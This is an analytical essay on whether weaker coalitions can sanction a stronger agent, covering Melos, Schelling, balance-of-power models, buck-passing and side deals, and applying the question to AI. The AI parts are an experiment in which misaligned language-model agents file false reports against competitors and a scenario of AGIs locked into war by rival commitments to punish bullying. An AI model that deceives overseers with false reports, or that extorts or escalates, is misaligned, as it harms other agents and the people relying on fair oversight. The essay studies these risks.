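# Whether collective sanctions can discipline an agent stronger than the coalition

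## What it means to be stronger than those who would punish you

Groups of people, states and other agents keep order partly through norms, shared rules about how members may treat one another. The members who punish a breach are often third parties, whom the breach did not directly harm. Researchers have found such punishment in every human population they have examined, though its severity varies widely. An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the violator may be stronger than the punishers.

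The people of Melos, a small Aegean island, faced this problem in 416 BC. Melos was a colony of Sparta and had at first stayed neutral in the war between Sparta and Athens. According to Thucydides's *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, Athens and its allies arrived with 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers and demanded that the Melians join the Athenian empire and pay tribute. The Melians offered friendship and neutrality instead. The Athenian envoys refused because, they said, their subjects would take this as weakness. The Melians trusted the gods and the Spartans to save them, but the Spartans never came. They surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children into slavery and later settled 500 colonists on the island.

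The envoys' best-known remark, in Richard Crawley's translation of *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, is that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Scholars of war have long asked whether this must be so, and AI researchers have more recently begun to ask it too. The question is whether a group of weaker agents can discipline a stronger one and, for AI, whether a norm against coercion would restrain a leading system or only the weaker ones.

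A sanction here is any loss or harm, from lost trade to war, that agents impose on another for breaking a norm. The coalition is the group of agents that could act together to impose it. Sanctions are much easier when the enforcer is strong, as a recent experiment illustrates. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) placed language-model agents in three simulated competitions (social media marketing, chatbot services and a shared fishery) and let them report one another for breaking the rules. When every report led to immediate removal, misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of the three settings the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Tracking each agent's reliability and penalizing repeated misbehavior more heavily worked better. The platform had to deal with false accusations, but it could remove any agent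 it chose, and nobody has that power over Athens.

### Coercion and brute force

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes two ways an agent can use its strength against others. Brute force takes something directly, while coercion makes the victim hand it over by threatening a harm that compliance would avert. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote. In one of his examples, from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but walking him to jail takes a painful hold that eases as long as he keeps moving, because the captor is relying on the man's own legs.

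Relative strength matters far more to brute force than to coercion. Opposing armies can cancel each other out, and only one side can overpower the other, but both can inflict harm. A group with no hope of victory may still have some power to hurt its adversary, although Schelling added that its willingness to use that power will depend on what the adversary can do in return.

The Athenians used both coercion and brute force at Melos. They began with coercion because, as their envoys explained, they could profit from leaving Melos intact. When the threat failed, they turned to brute force, which won them the island but no Melians to pay tribute. An anti-coercion norm, meaning a shared rule that agents refuse or punish threats made to extract concessions, applies only to the opening demand. An agent that can seize everything it wants doesn't need to threaten anyone, so a rule against threats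 barely constrains it. The norm constrains a stronger agent only to the extent that the agent wants something it cannot seize.

Sanctions are themselves coercive. Schelling counted the punishment of criminals as a use of the power to hurt, since the threat of jail is meant to change behavior before anyone is jailed. An anti-coercion norm therefore cannot forbid all threats. It has to forbid threats that extract concessions but allow threats that punish such extraction, and the agents concerned have to agree on which threats are which.

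### Commitment races

Failing to agree on the line could be disastrous because of what the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race, in which each agent hurries to bind itself to a demand before the others can. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to yield without retaliating and yield to credible threats themselves. Each does better by committing early, before it has learned or thought much, and two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may both throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general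 intelligences (AI systems with broad, human-level or greater abilities) that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

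A shared norm is attractive because it would address both parts of the problem. If agents agree in advance on what counts as coercive, their separate resolutions against bullying no longer conflict. And if third parties reliably refuse or punish coercive commitments, an agent gains little by making one first. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes a modest version of this idea, in which AI systems could together build an arbitrator to verify one another's commitments, with minimal non-aggression principles to prevent its use for extortion. The rationale is that extortion destroys value, so banning it would on average benefit the participants.

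The claim about the average agent doesn't cover one strong enough to come out ahead from extortion, which has no such interest in banning it. Kokotajlo himself listed, among the reasons to worry, that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones. Concern for reputation may not restrain such an agent either. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out that higher stakes in a contest for expansion mean fewer future dealings to protect, since one player may be able to wipe out the rest. Kokotajlo held his claims tentatively, and some critics doubt that capable agents would enter such contests. But if they do, the norm would have to restrain the strongest participant as well as the others.

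### Three grades of strength

How hard it would be to discipline a stronger agent depends on what "stronger" means. Suppose five agents hold 100 units of resources in total. The strongest has 40 and the others have 25, 15, 10 and 10. The strongest agent is *stronger than each punisher*, but the other four have 60 units combined and could outmatch it by acting together.

Suppose the agent with 25 units is a rival of the other three and will not fight beside them. Those three have only 35 units against the strongest agent's 40. The strongest agent is then *stronger than any coalition likely to form*, although nobody's resources have changed. If it instead held 55 of the 100 units, it would be *stronger than all the others together* and would have crossed what balance-of-power models treat as the majority threshold.

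These grades call for different remedies. An agent that is merely stronger than each punisher faces the ordinary prospect of its neighbors joining forces. Where the only obstacle is that a sufficient coalition is unlikely, the obstacle is political, and a settled quarrel or a new common fear could remove it quickly. Against an agent stronger than all the others together, no amount of diplomacy among them will produce a winning force, and they have to find some method that does not depend on winning. (Adding up resources is of course a simplification. Distance, poor coordination and the type of contest all affect how much of a coalition's strength counts.)

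Most discussions of "the strong", including those by specialists, fail to distinguish these grades of strength. In the literature on American power after the Cold War, for example, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (2009) defined a unipolar system as one in which a single state's share of capabilities puts it unambiguously in a class by itself. Such a state need not outweigh all the others combined. Yet they also wrote that the United States probably spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined, while their own table for 2006 put its share at 46 percent of the world total. Among the seven major powers alone, the American share was about 66 percent.

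Whether a state is stronger than each of the others or stronger than all of them combined also depends on the measure. In figures that Ikenberry and colleagues gathered, the United States produced 27.5 percent of world output in 2006, about three times as much as second-place Japan but far less than all other countries combined. By some estimates, it accounted for more than half of the world's spending on military research and development, which is more than all other countries combined.

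In a single sentence of *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro (2011) described an American military ten times as powerful as "any other" and an ocean-going navy superior to "all others combined". Jervis (2009) was more careful in *Unipolarity*, writing that no other state "or plausible coalition" could challenge the leading state's core security, which is a claim about the coalitions likely to form. He added that this does not make all of the leading state's values safe or let it get everything it wants.

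Athens in 416 BC also belonged to the middle grade. Its fleet kept Sparta away from Melos, but Athens was not stronger than all its possible enemies together. Eleven years later it lost that fleet in battle to the Spartan commander Lysander. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that no one in Athens slept one night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Almost all of the Greek world deserted Athens after the battle, and Lysander gave the surviving Melians back their state. This hardly counts as a sanction, since Sparta was fighting a long war for its own reasons. But it does show that the envoys' remark about the strong and the weak held for little more than Athens against Melos in 416 BC.

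### Two conditions for a working sanction

A sanction has to meet two conditions, whatever form it takes. The first concerns the violator. Let G be what it gains by breaking the norm, p the chance that the others punish it, and L the loss it suffers if they do. The prospect of punishment deters it when

p × L > G.

Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of p, so a coalition that is willing to act but cannot show that it is may deter nobody. Superior strength can affect every term. A stronger agent can often demand more (a higher G), absorb more punishment (a lower L) and frighten off some of the punishers (a lower p).

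The other condition is that each punisher must expect to gain more than it loses by joining. This condition can fail even when the coalition has ample strength. Suppose a strong agent extorts a concession worth 30 from a small neighbor, and five other agents could respond. A successful sanction would reduce the violator's payoff by 50, and each agent that joins raises the probability of success by 0.16.

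| Agents that join | Chance of punishment (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | More than the gain of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 40 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.64 | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.48 | 24 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If the violator expects all five to join, it does better to leave its neighbor alone. But once the extortion has taken place, each of the five does better to stay out, whatever the other four do. A successful sanction is worth 20 to each agent, because it makes a similar demand on that agent less likely. One agent's participation raises the chance of success by only 0.16, which is worth 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 to it, and joining brings a loss of 6 from reduced trade and retaliation. If all five joined, each would come out ahead by 0.8 × 20 − 6 = 10. Instead nobody joins, and a violator that foresees this keeps its 30.

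Agents could try to make joining worthwhile by also punishing those who stay out. In the example, any penalty above 2.8 would be enough. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this idea famous in 1986 with simulations in which punishing non-punishers helped keep a norm alive. The evidence is shakier than its fame suggests. *Appearances can be deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo 2005) rebuilt Axelrod's model and could obtain the opposite results by running it for longer or slightly changing some of the parameters. A strong violator can also threaten reprisals against those who join. If the threat raises the cost of joining from 6 to 20, the penalty for staying out has to exceed 16.8. The violator needs to deter only two of the five members to make the violation profitable.

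The argument at Melos over a Spartan rescue was largely about this second condition. The Melians reasoned that Sparta would lose its friends' confidence if it abandoned its own colonists. The Athenians answered that prospective allies look for superior power, that the Spartans were more cautious than most, and that they were unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea. The Athenians correctly judged the burden a rescue would place on Sparta.

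A weaker group has five main ways of trying to meet these conditions against a stronger agent. Its members can pool their forces, if together they are stronger than the agent. They can withhold something it needs and cannot easily seize or replace. They can refuse to give in to its threats, which reduces the gain from coercion rather than increasing the loss. They can threaten damage that it will not accept, even if they would lose the resulting war. Finally, they can rely on its fear of being overtaken, because an agent that expects to become weaker has a reason to uphold norms that will protect it later.

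## The half-of-all-resources threshold in models of the balance of power

Theorists of international politics use the term balancing for the pooling of forces against a strong or threatening state, and balance of power for the arrangement this is supposed to produce. Writers have argued for more than two centuries about whether this arrangement protects weaker states. Since the 1980s, political scientists have built mathematical models of it that give precise answers to one part of the question, which is how strong an agent can become before the others can no longer stop it. In several of these models, the threshold is half of all resources.

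### The Niou-Ordeshook model

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published the best-known of these models in 1986, and Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, gives a compact account of it. Each state i holds resources r_i, and the total

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

stays constant. Resources are both what states want and what they fight with. A coalition that holds more than R/2 is certain to defeat everyone outside it and can take whatever the losers have. States want to gain resources, but not if the gain would expose them to elimination later, and they would rather gain by negotiation than by war.

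A winning coalition can then make a threat by proposing a new distribution that favors its members at the expense of one or more outsiders. A threatened state can respond with a counterthreat, which is a different distribution backed by a different winning coalition. This usually requires persuading at least one of the states that made the threat to switch sides. A counterthreat is viable if the threatened state survives under it and nobody can respond with a further proposal that eliminates that state.

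Niou and Ordeshook distinguished two kinds of stability and proved a theorem about each. A system has *system stability* if no state faces elimination, though some may lose resources. It has *resource stability* if no state can be made to give up any resources, so the distribution stays fixed.

All states survive if and only if each of them is essential, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimum winning coalition. Such a coalition holds more than half of all resources but would lose that majority if any member left. An essential state therefore always has something to offer, because some coalition needs it to win. Any majority that includes an inessential state would still be a majority without it, so the other members do better to divide up its resources.

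The distribution is frozen only when one state holds exactly half of all resources. The others together hold the same amount, which is not enough to defeat it. With a partner, the large state could defeat the rest, but no partner will help it grow past half, because it could then defeat the partner too. If the partner kept all the gains, the large state would have no reason to take part. When every state holds less than half, some majority can profit at the expense of those outside it.

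Four ways of dividing 300 units, where half is 150, show how the theorems work.

| Distribution | Strongest against all others | Essential states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | 120 against 180 | All five | All survive, but resources may change hands |
| 150, 50, 50, 40, 10 | 150 against 150 | All five | All survive, and the distribution is frozen |
| 100, 100, 90, 10 | 100 against 200 | The three largest | The others can eliminate the state with 10 |
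| 160, 50, 50, 40 | 160 against 140 | Only the strongest | The strongest can eliminate the rest |

In (100, 100, 90, 10), any two of the larger states already have a majority, so none of them needs the state with 10 units. A state of the same size is safe in (150, 50, 50, 40, 10), because the state with 150 needs just one partner for a majority and even the smallest will do. In this model, a weak state's safety depends on whether its few resources could decide a contest, not on its size.

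In the distribution (160, 50, 50, 40), the strongest state holds more than half of all resources, and nothing protects the other three. Together they have 140 units, so they cannot match it however well they cooperate. In the model, any group of states that would profit from a coalition can form one, so no state is safe only because its opponents quarrel.

### Survival by payment

A state in this model may have to give up most of its resources to survive. Suppose that in (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) the three largest states threaten to eliminate the two smallest and divide their 80 units, producing (150, 75, 75, 0, 0). One of the threatened states can instead offer 30 of its 40 units to the strongest state. Together they have 160 units, a majority, and the transfer produces (150, 50, 50, 40, 10). The strongest state ends up with 150 units either way, but accepting the offer avoids a war. Since it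 now holds exactly half of all resources, the distribution is frozen. The state that made the offer keeps 10 units and its independence, and the other threatened state loses nothing.

The weak state saved itself by paying one of its attackers, and no state was punished. The strongest state joined in a threat and gained 30 units, which is the kind of gain an anti-coercion norm is meant to prevent. The four weaker states had 180 units between them, more than enough to defeat it, but never used them. The theorem guarantees that essential states will not be eliminated, but it does not rule out extortion. In this model, paying tribute, which the Melians refused to do, is an ordinary way to survive.

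Coalitions in this model form to obtain resources, not to enforce norms. The four weaker states could threaten the strongest, but its past conduct would not affect their decision. To model norm enforcement, one would have to add a reason for states to prefer attacking violators. The model does establish that states with less than half of all resources between them cannot win by force, whatever their reason for acting.

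The 1986 version assumed that coalitions could carry out their agreements. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, dropped that assumption and modeled states as moving in sequence, with no outside power to enforce agreements. They again found conditions under which every state keeps its sovereignty. They were modest about this result, comparing their model to the "frictionless planes" of introductory physics.

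### When the victim can fight back

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) presents another model from the same period, in which the victim does not always pay off an attacker. States move in sequence and can redirect their forces during a war. Suppose two states attack a third, and no state has more than half of the total resources, R/2. The victim can direct all its resistance at one attacker and leave the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker then absorbs the victim's resources and approaches R/2. Before it passes that point, the opposed attacker has to change sides and help the victim, or it will be eliminated next.

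The victim survives because its attackers cannot trust each other. Wagner suggested the American-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany as a possible real case. The same reasoning explains two of the paper's less intuitive findings, that conflicts of interest promote stability and that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. If two attackers could bind themselves to a fair division of the spoils, neither would have reason to rescue the victim. A device that makes commitments easier to verify, such as the arbitrator proposed for AI systems, could therefore help a coalition of attackers as well as one of enforcers.

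Niou and the political scientist Robert Powell each pointed out to Wagner that the victim could do better by immediately giving the unopposed attacker just enough to reach R/2, as in the example above. Wagner replied that this works only if the opposed attacker has no opportunity to respond before the transfer is complete. If the opposed attacker can respond, it can make a counteroffer, and both it and the victim will prefer to join against the unopposed attacker. In (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), the two states with 50 units had each hoped to gain 25 and would get nothing from the deal, so they would have reason to interfere. Whether weak states give up resources or resist therefore depends partly on whether the transfer is slow enough for other states to respond.

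Contrary to much of the earlier literature, Wagner also found that systems of two, three, four or five states can be stable when total resources are constant, and that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. Some distributions lead to peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these are unequal. The frozen distribution in the Niou-Ordeshook model is also unequal, with one state holding as much as all the others combined. If these models are right, a coalition that wants stability should keep the strongest agent from holding more than half of all resources, but should not necessarily try to make all agents the same size.

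### Growth and preventive war

The models described so far hold total resources fixed, so a state can grow only by taking from others. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose extended the theory in a 1989 book to include economic growth, war costs, geography and preventive war, in which states attack a rival now because they expect it to be too strong later.

Take the distribution (120, 80, 60, 40). Every state is essential, and the three smaller ones have 180 units against the strongest state's 120. If all four economies doubled, the shares would stay the same and nobody would be in new danger. But if only the strongest doubled, the distribution would become (240, 80, 60, 40). The new total is 420, half of it is 210, and the strongest state has passed the threshold without taking anything from anyone. (With the others standing still, any growth above 50 percent would be enough.)

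States that foresee this have a reason to act while they still have a majority, but they do not have to destroy the growing state. If growth doubles whatever the strongest state still has and leaves everything else unchanged, taking 20 units from it now is enough. It would then grow from 100 units to 200 while the others held 200 between them, leaving it with exactly half. It could also give up the 20 units voluntarily to avoid a war it would lose.

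A promise of good behavior would not adequately replace the transfer of 20 units, because once the strongest state has 240 units, nobody can punish it for breaking its word, and the others know this in advance. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. A pledge to respect an anti-coercion norm after passing the threshold has the same problem. The transfer avoids it because it changes what the state will be able to do later, whatever it then wants.

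Preventive war is hard to reconcile with norm enforcement, however, because the strongest state in this example has threatened no one. The others act against it because of what it will be able to do, and if they demand 20 units under threat of war, they are the ones practicing coercion. A norm against all such demands would protect the growing state until it was strong enough to protect itself, but permitting them would allow attacks on any agent expected to become too strong. The coalition would have to decide beforehand what growth or acquisitions count as a violation, and the models help with that only by locating the threshold.

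### Power and the division of benefits

In the models above, whoever can win takes whatever is available. Powell (1996) instead considered two states that bargain over whether to revise the existing division of benefits between them and may go to war if they fail to agree. Scholars had long disputed whether war is less likely when two sides are evenly matched or when one is clearly superior. In earlier formal work, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found war least likely when power was uneven, while Fearon found that the distribution of power made no difference.

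Powell finds that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division that force would be expected to produce, which supports neither side of the old dispute. Suppose one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war for everything the two states have, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the total by fighting. War is then worth 50 percent of the total to the stronger state and 30 percent to the weaker. Neither gains by fighting if a peaceful division gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 percent. If the stronger state has only 30 percent, it can credibly threaten war to get more. The weaker state may make concessions, but it may offer too little if it is unsure how much will satisfy its opponent.

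Here too, peace comes from giving strong agents roughly what they could take. An anti-coercion norm tends to preserve the existing division of benefits, which is relatively easy while that division reflects the balance of strength and becomes harder as the two diverge. An agent whose power is growing much faster than its share of the benefits has the most to gain from breaking the norm. Powell's model has only two states, though, so it describes a coalition only to the extent that the coalition's members act as one.

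### How far the results depend on the assumptions

A later result makes the balance of power look considerably more protective than Niou and Ordeshook's theorems do. In *The Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2001) assumed that every threatened country can serve as a crucial coalition partner in deterring any threat. Under that assumption, members of minimum winning coalitions survive without losing any resources. If one assumes only that some coalition is always available to deter any threat, the guarantee also covers countries that belong to no minimum winning coalition, such as the state with 10 units in (100, 100, 90, 10).

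These guarantees come close to the discipline that a norm against coercion requires, since the strong would gain nothing from threats. But much of this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that a deterring coalition will be there when someone needs it. Horowitz listed several things that could make the mechanism fail, including uncertainty combined with a taste for risk, reluctance to fight, technology that favors the attacker, economic growth, and rigid alliances or rivalries. He proposed that empirical work concentrate on how much each one matters. Several correspond to assumptions in the Niou-Ordeshook model that later work has relaxed.

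The assumption that the larger side always wins is the most obviously unrealistic. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, replaced it with a probability. In their model of three rivals sharing power, attackers with combined strength a defeat defenders with combined strength d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α).

α measures how decisive superior strength is. If α = 2, a side with 60 percent of the total strength beats a side with 40 percent about 69 percent of the time. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the older models. In peacetime, each player receives a share of the benefits equal to its share of the total strength.

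The threshold stays at one half after this change. Whenever α is greater than 1, a player with more than half of the strength prefers attacking both of the others to keeping the peace, and the strongest player never wants to fight both others together if it has less than half. But the consequences of crossing the threshold are much milder. With α = 2, a player with 55 percent of the strength wins a war against the other two about 60 percent of the time. Attacking raises the player's expected share by only 5 percentage points, with a 40 percent risk of losing everything. Polborn and Polborn assumed that war destroys nothing and that players do not mind risk. If war destroyed more than about 8 percent of the prize, this player would do better to leave the others alone.

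A coalition with slightly less than half of the total strength may therefore still deter the stronger agent. It would probably lose, but it can make the outcome doubtful enough that the stronger agent prefers peace. Its chance of winning falls as the gap widens. With the same value of α, a player with 80 percent of the strength defeats the others about 94 percent of the time. The threshold is sharper when superior strength produces victory more reliably, and this may differ greatly between a naval war, a trade war and a contest between computer programs.

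Being below the threshold does not ensure stability either. Polborn and Polborn found that most three-way divisions of power are unstable, because two players often gain by attacking the third even though they foresee that they will then fight each other.

The Niou-Ordeshook results also depend on resources being transferable. Otherwise, a state can't protect itself by handing over resources, and a coalition can't reassure its weaker members by choosing how to divide what it takes. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied juntas in which the larger side simply removes the losers from power. In an example that Polborn and Polborn take up, four members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have a combined strength of 21, just enough to defeat the strongest. But the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two, who have only 10 between them, and could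 remove them too. They foresee this and leave the strongest alone. If the strongest member's 20 units had been transferable, the three could have agreed to divide them so that they ended up with 20, 13 and 8, and nobody had a majority. Skill, reputation and geographical position mostly can't be transferred the way money and territory can.

Niou and Ordeshook further assumed that everyone knows how strong everyone is. This assumption matters little far from the threshold, since states don't need an exact figure to see that an agent with 20 percent of all resources can be outmatched. Near the threshold, small errors have large effects. If the other states believe that a rival has 47 percent when it really has 52, they may put off acting until they no longer can. If they make the opposite mistake, they may surrender to an agent they could have beaten. A growing state therefore has an incentive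 to conceal its growth, because preventive action depends on others noticing that it is approaching the threshold.

Even with perfect knowledge, states would not know what the others intend to do. *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (2017) examined a game in which countries divide their strength among their adversaries, and a country survives if the attacks on it do not exceed its own total strength. When all countries are adversaries, an equilibrium in which they balance one another exists if and only if no country is stronger than all the others combined, which is again the threshold at one half. Yet if every country is strictly weaker than its adversaries combined, there is also an equilibrium in which only one country survives.

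With strengths of 8, 6 and 4, either all three countries can survive or only the weakest can. All three survive if the two strongest direct 5 units at each other, the strongest and the weakest direct 3 at each other, and the two weakest direct 1 at each other, because every attack is matched. Suppose instead that the two strongest spend everything on each other and the weakest spends everything on attacking the strongest. The strongest then faces 10 units with 8, the second strongest faces 8 with 6, and only the weakest survives. Neither loser can save itself by changing only its own plan. A balance is therefore possible when every country holds less than half of all resources, but this condition does not guarantee it.

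Earlier games of this type already let countries support friends as well as attack enemies. Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, also let a country sacrifice some of its friends for a larger overall gain. They call a country safe if its own strength and its friends' support exceed the attacks on it, precarious if the two are equal, and in danger if the attacks are greater. When all countries are enemies and one is stronger than the rest combined, it alone is safe. With strengths of (160, 50, 50, 40), the strongest country can match each of the others exactly and have 20 units left. The others are precarious but not doomed, a milder outcome than in the Niou-Ordeshook model. Zhang and colleagues proved that every distribution of power has an equilibrium in which no country is in danger. Using data on national capabilities during the Second World War, they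 predicted which countries would be safe with more than 70 percent accuracy in each year. This suggests that strength and relationships help predict a country's safety, though the predictions were wrong for many countries.

### A test with human players

The models assume that states calculate perfectly, which people do not. In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) tested whether the models' propositions would hold for human players in a more complicated setting. Seven players at a time took part in a simulation of international politics over the Internet, which allowed far more runs than a classroom exercise would have. Van Belle drew four propositions about the distribution of power, the number of actors and stability from the work of Wagner, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, and turned them into five testable hypotheses. The outcome was the number of players left at the end.

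The analyses that related one factor at a time to survival gave clear statistical results, but when Van Belle analyzed several factors together, the results were what the article calls "a modest surprise". Any single pairing, such as that between the size of the strongest player and the survival of the rest, may therefore mean less than it appears to. The distribution of resources and the number of actors change together as players drop out, so their effects are hard to separate. The players were also in a game, and people may take risks with an imaginary country that no government would take with a real one.

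*Regime change and system stability* (Van Belle 2000) describes a follow-up using a seven-player simulation, which Van Belle had designed to isolate the effects of the international system from those of domestic politics. Changes of regime within the simulated states still increased the threats to the players' survival. The formal models leave out such changes, so a state with 40 units is the same whoever governs it, and its partners can count on those units for as long as their interests coincide. Members of a real coalition have to consider whether an ally's next government will still want to fight.

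## Whether a coalition that is strong enough will form

A group of agents may hold most of the strength in a system and still fail to use it together. In 313 BC, during China's Warring States period, the state of Qin wanted to attack Qi but worried about Qi's alliance with Chu, another large state. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about two centuries later and may have embellished the story, Qin's envoy promised the king of Chu 600 li of land if he broke with Qi. The king did so, and the envoy then claimed to have offered only six li. Chu went to war with Qin without Qi's help and lost. Qin later conquered its rivals one by one. Qi, which lay farthest away, mostly stayed out of these wars and was the last to fall, in 221 BC.

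Chu had accepted a separate deal. Qi was buck-passing, or leaving others to oppose the stronger agent. Either a separate deal or buck-passing can ruin a coalition whose combined strength would be ample.

### Buck-passing and the danger of going first

In the earlier example of five agents with 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units, suppose the larger side always wins. The strongest makes demands that would gain it 30 and make each of the other four lose 10. A sanction would stop the demands, but each agent taking part would lose 4. If all four join, each loses 4 instead of 10.

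The coalition needs more than 40 units. It would still have 45 without the agent that has 15, and 50 without one of the two agents that have 10. Any one of these three can therefore stay out, save its 4 and still be protected. If two of them stay out, the coalition has at most 40 units and fails.

The introduction to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) notes that distance adds to the temptation to let others resist. A faraway state has to pay to move its forces within reach of the hegemon, and it can count on the hegemon's neighbors to resist because they have no choice.

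The neighbors can, however, choose to submit. Suppose the coalition takes time to assemble and the strongest agent can inflict a loss of 12 on whichever member moves first. That member loses 16 even if the sanction succeeds, compared with 10 if nobody acts. All four would join an existing coalition, but none will start one. The other three could compensate the first mover out of the 6 each saves, but they have no reason to do so once the sanction has succeeded. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a frontline state facing overwhelming force may prefer a mild form of domination to the risk of annihilation.

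### Separate deals

Even if all four agents are willing to join and nobody has to go first, the strongest agent can break the coalition by paying one member to stay out. The obvious choice is the agent with 25 units, the only one whose absence would make the coalition fail.

| Choice of the agent with 25 units | Strength against the 40 | Its own result | Each of the other three | The strongest agent |
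|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the sanction | 60 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Stays out unpaid | 35 | −10 | −10 | +30 |
| Stays out for a payment of 7 | 35 | −3 | −10 | +23 |

Any payment above 6 is enough. The bribed agent still ends up worse off than if the strongest agent had made no demands, but better off than if it fought.

The other three could try to outbid the strongest agent. Each saves 6 if the sanction succeeds, so together they can offer up to 18, which raises the price of the deal from 6 to 24. The strongest agent can pay up to 30, so it still wins. It wins whenever it gains more from the violation than the whole coalition would gain by stopping it, which here is 24. If the demands cost each victim 12 instead of 10, the coalition would gain 32 in total and could keep its member from taking the deal. Very destructive violations are therefore easier to organize against than those that mainly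 move wealth from one agent to another. In practice the strongest agent also has the advantage of deciding alone, while its opponents must first agree on who pays.

A promise of payment can be broken later, as the king of Chu discovered. It has the same commitment problem as a growing state's pledge of good behavior, so a careful member would ask for payment in advance. The member would also have to consider that it may face the next demand without allies.

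Kaufman and colleagues, drawing on Victoria Hui's research on ancient China, suggest that such divide-and-conquer tactics are likely to work best when the coalition matters most. The political scientist Stephen Walt, however, found little evidence that states in the Middle East chose their allies to obtain economic or military aid. His result concerns buying allies, though, and paying a state to stay out of a war should usually cost less than paying it to join one.

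### Joining the stronger side

Instead of standing aside, some agents join the violator, which theorists call bandwagoning. Walt treated this as giving in to a threat, and concluded that states seldom do it and usually balance against the threat instead. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions as well as its overall power.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this definition leaves out most of the behavior. He argued that states balance to protect what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state can bandwagon when nobody is threatening it. He called the profit-seeking kind "predatory buck-passing", since the state rides free on someone else's conquests. Italy's declaration of war on France in June 1940, when France was close to defeat, fits the description.

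Part of this dispute is about definitions, because bandwagoning looks more common if it includes joining the stronger side for gain as well as out of fear. But the two motives call for different remedies. A coalition can win over frightened states by offering to protect them. Protection will not sway a state that wants a share of the spoils, so the coalition would have to reduce the spoils or punish those who take them.

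A government's interests may also differ from its country's. Deborah Larson, whose work Schweller reviews, argued that a weak regime may side with a great power because doing so ends foreign subversion, undermines domestic rivals and brings in economic help. A stronger agent that wants to break a coalition may then need to satisfy only a member's government, which can take much less than compensating the whole country.

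### Uncertainty about who is the threat

Before agents can act together, they have to agree on whom to act against. Walt's theory holds that states balance against threats, and Nazi Germany should be an easy case for it. The political scientist Robert Kaufman argued that the theory fails even there, because the Western democracies appeased Hitler and rearmed slowly. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Even if Walt is right, a coalition that waits for intentions to become clear gives the stronger agent years to grow.

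There may also be several potential hegemons. Kaufman and colleagues note that opposing one can help another, particularly when a newcomer is challenging an established power. A state may reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a weaker one next door, and find that it has helped the distant power overcome its most dangerous rival.

In the 730s BC, Israel and Damascus attacked the kingdom of Judah, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria. According to the Second Book of Kings, King Ahaz of Judah instead sent silver and gold to the Assyrian king and asked for rescue. The Assyrians took Damascus and much of Israel, and Judah became an Assyrian vassal.

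An anti-coercion norm might reduce this uncertainty. Agents often disagree about who will be dangerous in ten years, but they may find it easier to agree on who has just made a threat. But the neighbors coercing Ahaz were weaker than Assyria, so a norm that simply punished whoever threatened first would have put third parties on Assyria's side.

### Land powers and sea powers in Europe

Most of the evidence on how often these obstacles prevail comes from Europe since 1495. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared five centuries of relations among the powers of continental Europe with those among the states that competed at sea around the world. They asked whether great powers allied against the leading state on land and the leading state at sea, and whether they did so more often as that state's share of military strength grew.

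On the continent, states often formed coalitions against a would-be hegemon, and were more likely to do so the stronger it was. Coalitions against the leading naval power were much rarer. As naval power became more concentrated, these coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. Leading sea powers have had smaller armies and have mostly wanted access to markets. Other states may resent their terms of trade with the sea power, but they fear invasion far more, and they often want its help against a threatening neighbor or a share in the trade it protects.

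Even on the continent, being the strongest power was not enough to provoke a coalition. Levy and Thompson (2007) reported in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers systematically balanced against land powers approaching hegemony but not against weaker leaders. In an earlier study, which Fiammenghi (2011) used in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, they found that the turning point came when the leading power held about one-third of the system's military resources.

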